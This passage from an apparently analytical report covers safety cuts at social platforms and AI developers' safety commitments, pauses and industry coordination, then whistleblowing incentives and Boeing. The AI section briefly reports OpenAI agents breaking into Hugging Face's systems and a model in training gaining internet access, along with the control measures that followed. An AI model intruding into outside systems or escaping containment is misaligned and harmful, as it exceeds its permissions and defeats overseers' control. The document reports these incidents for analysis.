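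None of the software that Tonneau and colleagues tested could catch most of the hate without also flagging many harmless tweets, and it did worst in non-European languages. But it ranked tweets well enough that about half of the hateful ones were among the 3.2% with the highest scores, so human reviewers could find much of the hate quickly by starting there. The researchers estimated that reviewing English tweets in this way could cut users' exposure to hate by 80%, at a cost of about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue.

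### Twitter after the 2022 takeover

Elon Musk bought Twitter on October 27, 2022, and soon dismissed much of its staff. The best figures on the safety teams come from *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024), a report by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, that summarizes answers the company was legally required to give.

| Staff worldwide | October 27, 2022 | May 31, 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
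| All trust and safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Trust and safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators employed by Twitter | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Moderators employed by contractors | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |

Most of the contractors who read posts kept their jobs, while four in five engineers left. The effects of losing engineers may take longer to appear, because detection software keeps running for a while after people stop updating it. Savage suggested a similar delay at airlines that run short of money.

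Twitter's median response time to reports of hateful conduct rose from 10 to 12 hours for tweets and from 16 to 28 hours for direct messages. Users also filed about 23% more reports per day than before the takeover, which may explain part of the increase. The slower responses mattered more for direct messages, where Twitter relied entirely on user reports to find hate.

Twitter disbanded its council of outside safety advisers in December 2022. Around the same time, it reinstated 6,103 banned accounts, a figure that apparently covers only Australia. Of these, 194 had been banned for hateful conduct. Twitter did not monitor the returning users more closely than others.

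In May 2024 the European Commission said that X had cut its moderation team by almost 20% since its previous transparency report, from October 2023, and had reduced the team's coverage from 11 EU languages to 7. The EU's Digital Services Act requires these reports, and also requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create.

### Hate speech and fake accounts on X

*X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025) is the longest study of what happened next, covering January 2022 to June 2023. The researchers collected English posts containing slurs from short, randomly chosen periods each day, then used software to remove those that were probably not hateful. They checked 100 of the remaining posts by hand and found that 91 were clearly harmful.

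The weekly number of hateful posts was about 50% higher after the takeover, while posts in general increased by only 8%. Posts with transphobic slurs increased the most, by 260%. Likes on hateful posts rose by 70%, mostly because there were more such posts, as each received only slightly more likes than before. *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an earlier and shorter study, found a larger increase, partly because it counted an insult that often did not target any group.

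Hickey and colleagues found no decrease in activity by fake or coordinated accounts after Musk took over Twitter, though he had promised to defeat spam bots. They detected coordinated accounts in three ways and found no significant change in how much those accounts posted. Randomly chosen accounts looked somewhat more like bots after the takeover, and posts promoting cryptocurrencies increased sharply.

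The study cannot show that staff cuts caused any of this. Hate speech began to rise shortly before the purchase, perhaps because users expected looser rules. The reinstated accounts and the new owner's public statements could also have contributed.

Twitter was also bad at removing hateful tweets before the takeover. Tonneau and colleagues found that 80% of the hateful tweets in their sample were still online five months later. Tweets that called for violence were no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets. Twitter was much better at removing scams and adult content. The five months ran into early 2023, so the new management shares responsibility for the result. But an earlier study found that in 2020 Twitter removed only 3.6% of hateful English tweets within a month. Cutting a safeguard that already worked poorly may do less measurable harm than the size of the cut suggests.

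### Meta's move to automated review

Meta announced 11,000 layoffs in November 2022 and about 10,000 more in March 2023. These figures cover the whole company, so they do not show how many safety jobs it cut.

In January 2025 Meta changed its rules and how it enforced them. It ended its fact-checking program in the United States in favor of Community Notes, in which users add corrections to posts. It also stopped using software to search for less serious violations and began relying on users to report them. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said automated scanning had led to "too many mistakes", according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*.

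That spring, 2,059 contract workers in Barcelona lost work when Meta ended its agreement with the outsourcing company Telus. Meta said this did not reduce its capacity to review posts, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Meta cắt giảm hơn 2.000 nhân viên kiểm duyệt nội dung*.

Meta then began to automate the reviews in which its staff had checked new features and algorithm changes for risks to privacy, children and public debate before release. In May 2025, OPB's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* described internal Meta documents, obtained by the broadcaster NPR, with plans to automate up to 90% of these reviews. Under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an instant decision. According to Engadget's *Meta will reportedly soon use AI for most product risk assessments*, Meta was considering automating even the reviews of risks to young people.

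Automated review lets teams release products sooner, but a questionnaire covers only risks that somebody has already thought of. Human reviewers could question a team about how people might misuse its product. Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle complex cases. Its privacy executive Rob Sherman went further and told the privacy association IAPP that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta" (*Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*). Outsiders cannot check how often the new process misses a danger, because Meta does not publish the decisions.

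In March 2026 Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company will let AI make decisions only where it has consistently outperformed existing methods in tests. People will still have the final say when users appeal the disabling of their accounts. In one early test, the AI found more than twice as many sexual solicitations as human reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

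The Financial Times reported that language models had already replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review in 2025, and that Meta expected to save billions of dollars a year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarizes the report, adds that Meta disputes that cost is the motive. Meta says its models make 13% fewer mistakes than people and catch 10% more violations. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) notes that Meta has not explained how it ran these tests or which languages they covered.

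Meta employees told The Guardian in November 2026 that some moderation teams had lost half or two-thirds of their people and that Meta's AI often removed legitimate posts, especially in languages other than English. According to Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta*, one employee tried to raise a problem with a team and found that Meta had disbanded it. The same employee said users now found it much harder to reach anyone who could correct a mistake.

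### Whether moderation at Meta got worse

Meta's own figures suggest that it now makes fewer wrongful removals. It estimated that 10% to 20% of its removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the figure was about 9% on Facebook and 8% on Instagram by mid-2026.

A platform can lower the share of its removals that are mistakes just by removing less. Suppose users post 1,000 items that break the rules. If the platform removes 1,000 items and 15% of those removals are mistakes, it catches 850 violations and misses 150. If it removes only 500 items and 9% are mistakes, it catches 455 and misses 545. The error rate is lower, but more than three times as many violations stay online.

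Meta therefore also publishes prevalence, an estimate of the share of all views that go to content that breaks its rules. For most kinds of content, prevalence has hardly changed since the end of 2024. Violent and graphic content on Facebook is the main exception.

| Quarter | Views of violent and graphic content, as a share of all views |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% |
| First quarter of 2025 | About 0.09% |
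| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% |

The share roughly tripled in a year and a half. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes the first increase partly to the company's efforts to make fewer mistakes, which amounts to saying that looser enforcement let more through. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that quarter's increases largely to changes in how reviewers labeled the samples. Meta blamed real-world events for the rise in 2026. Staff cuts may have had little to do with the increase, since wars and attacks do produce more violent footage and the labeling change makes figures from before and after it hard to compare.

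AI seems to have improved some kinds of enforcement. Adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026, a drop Meta credits to language models.

It may become harder to tell whether moderation is improving. Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that AI would also help measure the prevalence of violating content in later reports. If similar models enforce the rules and measure the results, they may miss the same posts, making prevalence look lower than it is.

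Outside evidence about wrongful removals is limited. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 514 cases on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. The increase could reflect more errors or more people reporting to the group, and not every case was a mistake. Infobae reports that across all the platforms the group monitored, only 98 of the 296 cases with a reported appeal had a documented reply. In June 2026, Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions, recommended human review of difficult appeals.

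### TikTok's cuts in Europe and the United States

TikTok has closed or reduced moderation teams in several countries. In 2025 it cut about 150 jobs in Germany, where the trade union ver.di said the company was replacing the Berlin team with AI and contractors. It also cut 300 jobs in the Netherlands. infoLibre reports 300 job cuts in London, while Capital reports that more than 400 trust and safety staff left the office there.

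On July 1, 2026, TikTok announced further cuts in Dublin. Reports again disagree, with infoLibre giving 667 jobs and most others about 300. Moise (2026) reports in *Moderarea postărilor pe TikTok se schimbă radical* that TikTok also plans to create hundreds of specialized positions in the city, so the lower figure may be the net loss. In August TikTok cut about 250 jobs in the United States and closed its Nashville office, according to 92Q's *DMV LOCAL RECAP*.

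TikTok describes the cuts as a reorganization around fewer, larger offices. Lo notes in *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* that the company did not attribute the July 2026 round to AI. TikTok assigns videos to moderators by language, so a cut in Dublin can affect people far from Ireland.

There is no good public measure of whether TikTok became less safe. The high share of its removals that are automated doesn't show whether it did, because that share would rise if human reviewers removed less, even if the software did no better. In November 2025 Chi Onwurah, chair of the British Parliament's science and technology committee, warned that the cuts could put users at risk.

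### Whether competition caused the cuts

Shleifer's argument begins with a firm that saves money and lowers its prices. Facebook, X and TikTok are free to most users, and they sell most advertising through auctions, where the price depends mainly on what advertisers will pay. A platform that dismisses its moderators usually keeps the savings, so its rivals have no lower price to match.

Platforms do compete for attention, however, and divisive posts often keep people engaged. A platform that removes them may lose some of that activity to a rival. This is closer to Dewatripont and Tirole's case of buyers who gain from misconduct, although many users would prefer a platform with less abuse.

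Falling revenue and higher interest rates better explain the first round of cuts. Meta's annual revenue fell for the first time in 2022, and the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5% by mid-2023. When Mark Zuckerberg announced the first layoffs, he blamed stronger competition as well as the economic downturn and the loss of data for targeting ads. A richer Meta might have kept more staff, as the income channel predicts. But Meta was growing quickly again by 2025 and kept replacing reviewers, which neither its income nor interest rates can explain.

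Of the companies that made cuts, Twitter came closest to needing them to survive. It had rarely made an annual profit, and Musk's purchase added about $13 billion of debt. He said in November 2022 that the company was losing over $4 million a day and had no choice but to cut staff. The pressure came from that debt and from departing advertisers, not from a cheaper rival. Musk also wanted fewer restrictions on speech, and this conviction must have shaped at least some of the changes, because financial pressure cannot explain why Twitter brought back banned users.

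Political pressure probably influenced Meta's decisions in January 2025. The company announced them less than two weeks before Donald Trump, who had long accused platforms of censoring conservatives, returned to office. Social Media Today describes the new approach as closer to what his administration expected. Zuckerberg said Meta had been censoring too much, and the company's own estimates of wrongful removals give that explanation some support. In Europe, politicians were pressing for more moderation, and Meta kept a separate process there for reviewing product risks, according to The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection*. TikTok cut staff in Europe despite that pressure, so politics cannot be the whole explanation.

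Better automation is the most likely reason for the cuts of 2025 and 2026. Language models had improved, human reviewers were expensive, and even a company with no competitors would have wanted the saving. Kaplan's complaint about automated scanning concerned older, simpler tools, so it does not contradict Meta's later enthusiasm for AI. If the new models make fewer mistakes than people, replacing people with them is an improvement, not corner-cutting. But the company controls the tests that would show this, and it benefits from the result.

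Companies may also have copied one another. Social Media Today points out that Meta adopted Community Notes after X did. X's survival with far fewer staff could have persuaded other executives that cuts were safe, even if their own business was not under threat. Such imitation would spread corner-cutting through an industry without the falling prices that Shleifer describes. Imitation is hard to separate from the other explanations, since companies that face the same politics and buy similar technology would make similar cuts anyway.

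### Advertisers who left X

Advertisers are a platform's main customers, and many do not want their brands next to hate speech. Julie Inman Grant, Australia's eSafety commissioner, made this point when she published X's staff figures, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. If enough advertisers leave, cutting safety staff can cost more than it saves.

Many large companies stopped advertising on Twitter within weeks of the takeover. In July 2023 Musk said that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. More advertisers left that November, after he endorsed an antisemitic post and a campaign group reported finding ads beside pro-Nazi content. The advertisers were reacting to what the public could also see, and few of them would have noticed the loss of 224 engineers.

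Several of the companies that left in 2023 were buying ads on X again by late 2024, though often on a small scale. X had sued a group of advertisers that August, accusing them of an illegal boycott, so some may have returned to avoid a lawsuit rather than because they thought the platform was safer. X is privately owned and does not publish full accounts, so it is hard to say how much of the lost revenue returned.

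X evidently cared about the lost revenue, but the loss did not lead it to rebuild its safety teams. The European Commission reported the further 20% cut in moderators about six months after the second group of advertisers left. Losing customers can even make safeguards harder to afford, as the income channel predicts.

### Fines under European and British law

The Digital Services Act sets common rules for every very large platform in the EU, wherever its owner is based. It allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. But it does not set a minimum number of moderators, so a platform can legally cut staff if it still manages its risks.

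In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. The decision concerned misleading verification badges, poor advertisement records and obstacles to researchers, and did not address staff cuts. In July 2026, three days after TikTok announced the new layoffs in Dublin, the Commission made a preliminary accusation that the company had failed to protect children. The timing does not show that earlier cuts caused the alleged failures.

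Tonneau and colleagues compared the cost of moderation with the maximum fines under two national laws. Effective review of English tweets would cost 1.3% of revenue, while Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Effective review of German tweets would cost about $21 million a year, while the German law in force when they collected their data set a maximum fine of €50 million.

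Large fines deter companies only if they expect to pay them. If a platform saves 1.3% of its revenue by not reviewing hate speech and risks a fine of 10% of revenue, it still saves money on average when the chance of that fine is below 13% a year. German law already required platforms to remove illegal hate speech when Tonneau and colleagues took their sample, and most of the hateful German tweets were still online five months later.

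## Safety commitments among competing AI developers

The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly write their own safety rules. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have each published a framework describing the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will add. In both frameworks, the company's promises depend partly on how careful its rivals are. Yet both companies delayed work on new models in 2026 for safety reasons, which would be unexpected in a simple race to the bottom.

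### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic used to promise that it would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, replaced that promise on February 24, 2026. The company now separates the plans it expects to carry out regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not commit to following alone. It promises to delay a model only in certain situations:

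| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it does |
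| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" roughly means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

The table has no row for a close competitor with weak safeguards, the situation Shleifer's argument is about, and Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case. The commitment in the second row requires strong evidence about all competitors, so it does not apply if even one is careless. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies and will have to use its judgment.

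Anthropic's own plans in the policy also fall short of what it recommends for the industry. For models that could help expert groups make new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more uses. But it recommends that the industry protect such models well enough that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to steal or misuse them.

Anthropic openly attributes the change to competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused could no longer do useful safety research. It adds that this had not happened yet.

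This argument is a version of the excuse "if I don't, a rival will" from section 1, and its strength depends on how rivals respond. Suppose a careful developer's models add 1 percentage point to the yearly risk of a disaster and a careless rival's add 3. If the careful developer pauses and the rival's contribution stays the same, the total falls from 4 to 3. The pause raises the total only if it pushes the rival's contribution above 4, perhaps because the rival wins the careful developer's customers and spends the money on faster development. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate how much a pause would change the rival's contribution.

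People disagree about how much the old promise was worth. In the online post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee who took significant responsibility for the change pointed out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. The employee also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter replied that moving from an unconditional to a conditional policy was a massive change. The commenter has the better argument, because a company that breaks a clear promise must at least explain itself in public.

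Version 3.0 also added some safeguards. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and it aims to have outside experts review these reports. Version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It requires OpenAI to have sufficient safeguards before deploying a model with "High" capability in one of these areas, and also during development if the capability is "Critical".

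OpenAI may lower these requirements if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, but only if it meets four conditions:

- It rigorously confirms that this has happened.
- It judges that lowering its safeguards does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to prove it.

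Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted OpenAI's statement that it "may adjust" its requirements. The next sentence of OpenAI's announcement listed conditions for doing so, which make the clause narrower than the quotation suggests.

The last condition limits how far standards can fall. If every developer had the same clause, each could lower its standards only to just above those of the least careful developer. The second condition gets easier to meet as rivals become less careful, because a risky model adds less to the total risk when a similar one is already available. OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions, and its leadership can reject its safety group's advice.

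Uncertainty about rivals has opposite effects in the two frameworks. OpenAI must confirm that a rival is careless before it can relax its safeguards, so the stricter rule stays in place when it is unsure. Anthropic has to delay only if it has evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind, and can otherwise continue. This difference matters because AI companies keep much of their work secret.

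### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company then paused some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Other delays followed:

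| Company | What it stopped | Reason it gave | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's cyber capability | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models | A model in training had gained limited internet access | 11 days |
| OpenAI, autumn | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | More time to meet its safety standards | No end date announced by mid-November |
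| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | Better security and alignment | At least six weeks |

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused some training environments during the summer.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes OpenAI's first pause. The company's framework called for halting development of a Critical model until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI instead introduced stricter controls, let the Astra work that met them continue, and paused the rest. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

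IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* gives the length of the September pause. Training resumed on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged holding back GPT-6.1 Astra and said that its new requirements slow model releases.

Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027 and may delay it again if its safeguards are not ready, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It also reassigned dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and was reassigning more than 100 others. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic said safety incidents had not prompted the delay.

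OpenAI said these measures brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring its models added about 20% to the computing needed to run them. A rival that did no such monitoring would save that computing.

There is little sign that either company lost customers because of the pauses. OpenAI has cited a competitive disadvantage, but *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports the claim without giving a figure for lost business. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of Astra had strained its computing capacity (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

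Investors did not punish Anthropic either. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. But the same announcement described how Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, and shares in several software companies fell that day. Investors may have cared more about the software replacement than about the delay.

A developer that pauses training can still sell its existing products, so most of the cost comes later, if competitors release better models first. Withholding a finished model from the market is a stronger test of a safety commitment, and OpenAI did that with GPT-6.1 Astra.

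The pauses show that competition does not force leading developers to ignore every danger. But OpenAI paused only after incidents or warnings that made the danger hard to ignore. OpenAI and Anthropic were also both in a strong position. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as winning the AI race, with two profitable quarters in a row. A developer struggling to catch up has less to spend on safeguards, as the income channel implies. A delay of weeks is also easier to accept than one of months.

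### Competition for employees

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes competition can also improve safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then become more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

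This is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and some care about how their employer behaves. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, workers' moral preferences also soften the race to the bottom. But the evidence is Amodei's own account, and he has an interest in the conclusion.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic pulls its rivals into two races, one toward better safety practices and one toward more powerful AI. If even the best current practices are inadequate, as he believes, the first race does not make up for the second. He also suspects that some applicants praise Anthropic's practices to fit in, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much applicants care about those practices.

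### Appeals for a common rule

Like the Staffordshire pottery owners, people inside AI companies have asked for rules that would also bind their competitors. In July 2026, employees published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Siddiqui reports that in September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies.

On September 12, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that AI companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. He warned that a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives could make the dangers worse. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

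1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

*'We must slow the pace'* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed to the first step alone and that Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. This is a small example of a race to the top, although admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination in the second step would be "legally challenging" without government support, probably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output.

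Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, replied that Amodei was right. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Musk nor Altman endorsed the whole plan. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta doubted that the industry needed to slow down. One large developer that stays out can undo a voluntary limit, because the others then have to abandon the limit or risk falling behind.

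On November 30, Amodei proposed principles for a law that would let authorities block the training or release of models that failed to meet safety standards. The law would also require companies to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic is testing a wait of only 14 days on its own. The shorter wait is consistent with competition holding the company back, though Amodei also describes it as a first step.

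OpenAI published its own proposal the same day, calling for common standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind. It suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's figures, and the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

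Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself at all. He accepts that commercial incentives cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Amodei made his appeal while Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could protect a leader's position, so outsiders have reason to examine who benefits from each proposed rule. This does not show that the danger is imaginary.

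### The White House accord and binding laws

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, recommended steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators. It is voluntary, so a company that ignores it risks criticism but no fine. It may still help companies that want to cooperate, since each can see what the others have promised.

The European Union and some US states have binding rules for AI developers. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit both laws. Illinois has SB 315, and New York's RAISE Act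 takes effect on January 1, 2027.

California's approach makes it riskier for a company to break its own commitments, but the company can still rewrite them if it publishes the new version and its reasons. A developer could legally add a competitor clause or remove a promise to pause. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a company that spends billions on computing. Europe's fines are large enough to matter if the Commission is willing to impose them.

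American state laws and the EU Act can cover foreign developers that offer models in those markets, but they have less influence over models that companies build and use elsewhere. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. The White House has taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but the hotline would not limit what developers in either country can build.

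## Employees who refuse or report

Firms depend on employees to carry out their decisions, and some employees will refuse to cut a corner or will report it. Refusal makes misconduct more expensive, because the firm loses time, has to find a replacement, and may have to pay more to anyone willing to do the work. Reporting makes detection more likely. Adding both to the formula from section 1, cutting a corner pays when

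saving > extra labor cost + probability of detection × penalty.

Suppose a firm would save 5 a unit by dropping a safeguard, with a 2% chance of getting caught and paying a penalty of 100 a unit. The expected penalty is 2, so the firm gains 3. If labor costs 30 a unit and workers demand 7% more to do work they object to, the gain falls to 0.90. If employees' reports also raise the chance of detection to 4%, the firm loses 1.10 a unit by dropping the safeguard.

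Both effects are weak when workers are easy to replace. The garment workers at Rana Plaza knew about the cracks in the building, but some went in because managers threatened to dismiss them. The effects are also weak when each worker sees only part of the task. An engineer who improves image recognition may not know that a customer will use it to choose military targets.

### Higher pay for objectionable work

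Industries that people consider immoral pay more. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, asked people in Switzerland how immoral they considered industries such as weapons, tobacco and consumer credit, then compared the ratings with wages. Wages were 7.4% to 14.8% higher for each standard deviation increase in perceived immorality, after adjusting for workers' experience, managerial duties and other characteristics. These industries could also pay more for reasons the data do not capture.

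To isolate the effect of morality, Schneider and colleagues ran a laboratory labor market with 240 participants. In one version, workers gave a client dishonest advice that probably lost the client money and deprived UNICEF of a malaria treatment. In the other, the advice was honest and did no harm. The honest job paid close to 2.90 Swiss francs on average, and the dishonest job paid about 2.60 more. Among participants who had lied for money in an earlier test, 91% offered to do the dishonest work, compared with 62% of the rest.

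In that market, refusing could prevent harm because some jobs stayed empty. In a second experiment, with 354 participants, computer-controlled workers filled any job that people turned down, so refusing could not prevent harm, as in the excuse "if I don't, a rival will". The work involved spreading a false claim about gun violence and moving donations from a gun-safety group to the National Rifle Association. Participants could limit the harm only by taking the job and paying a small amount to move less money.

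Still, only about 79% of the scrupulous participants sought the work, compared with 97% of the less scrupulous. In the last five rounds the job paid 0.95 francs, while a job that moved donations in the opposite direction paid about 0.60. People evidently dislike taking part in harm even when refusing doesn't prevent it, so a firm may have to pay extra even if it can always find someone willing.

But refusal also changes who does the work. Across the harmful and beneficial jobs, scrupulous workers chose the costly action that improved the outcome 40% of the time, compared with 16% for other workers. When scrupulous people leave a harmful industry, the colleagues who remain may do less to limit the damage.

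These premiums apply to whole jobs or industries with a bad reputation. An ordinary firm that quietly skips inspections may pay no premium, since applicants do not know that it skips them.

### Who exposes fraud

Employees expose more large corporate frauds in the United States than auditors or the securities regulator do. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at companies with over $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the fraud.

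| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| News media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

The table leaves out some smaller groups and stock analysts. It probably understates employees' role, because some secretly tip off journalists or regulators. The study covers only frauds that came to light and led to a substantial lawsuit, so it cannot show how often employees stay silent.

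Money seems to make employees more willing to report. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reports fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the legal protection Congress gave corporate whistleblowers in 2002 had any effect, although their data end only two years later.

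Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, tested the effect of rewards more directly. Three appeals-court decisions had increased what whistleblowers could expect to earn, but only in some parts of the country. In a sample of more than 5,000 lawsuits filed from 1994 to 2012, the number of suits rose by 6.9% in the affected courts. The Justice Department also spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case, and the share of suits that ended in a settlement rose slightly, which suggests that the rewards did not bring the many baseless claims critics had predicted. Employees were no less likely to raise the problem inside the company first.

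### What happens to people who report

Dyck and colleagues found that 82% of the employees they could name said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had had their duties significantly changed. Dey and colleagues point out that this figure is based on only 17 people.

In a larger sample, retaliation was common but its lasting effects were often moderate. According to the whistleblowers' lawsuits, which give only their side, companies fired more than a third of them and harassed about 16%. Only 21% reported no retaliation. By their account, most companies ignored the problem, 10% tried to cover it up, and just 6% opened an internal investigation.

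Dey and colleagues then compared whistleblowers with similar colleagues who had not reported. Whistleblowers' annual income, estimated from the neighborhoods where they lived, was up to 8.6%, or $6,500, lower in the years after they reported. They were no more likely to divorce or go bankrupt. The expected reward was about $140,000, or more than 21 years of the lost income. But this average includes some very large awards, and a person who loses the case gets nothing.

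The False Claims Act covers only fraud against the government. An employee who reports a dangerous product sold to private customers usually faces the same risk of retaliation with no chance of a reward.

Some evidence suggests that firms behave better after employees expose them. In a 2017 study, the accounting researcher Jaron Wilde compared firms whose employees had accused them of financial wrongdoing with similar firms. Accounting irregularities and aggressive tax avoidance declined at the accused firms, and the improvement lasted at least two years. Some of these firms may have been at their worst when the employee spoke up and would have improved anyway. Others may have become better at hiding misconduct.

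### Boeing

Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large passenger jets. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its most popular jet with engines that use less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new plane. But in July 2011 American Airlines, a longtime Boeing customer, ordered 260 jets from Airbus. Within weeks Boeing committed to the 737 MAX, an update of a 1960s design that it could deliver sooner than a new plane.

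Airlines did not want to pay for retraining their pilots. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if regulators required simulator training for the 737 MAX, which gave Boeing a strong reason to present the plane as nearly identical to earlier 737s. The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

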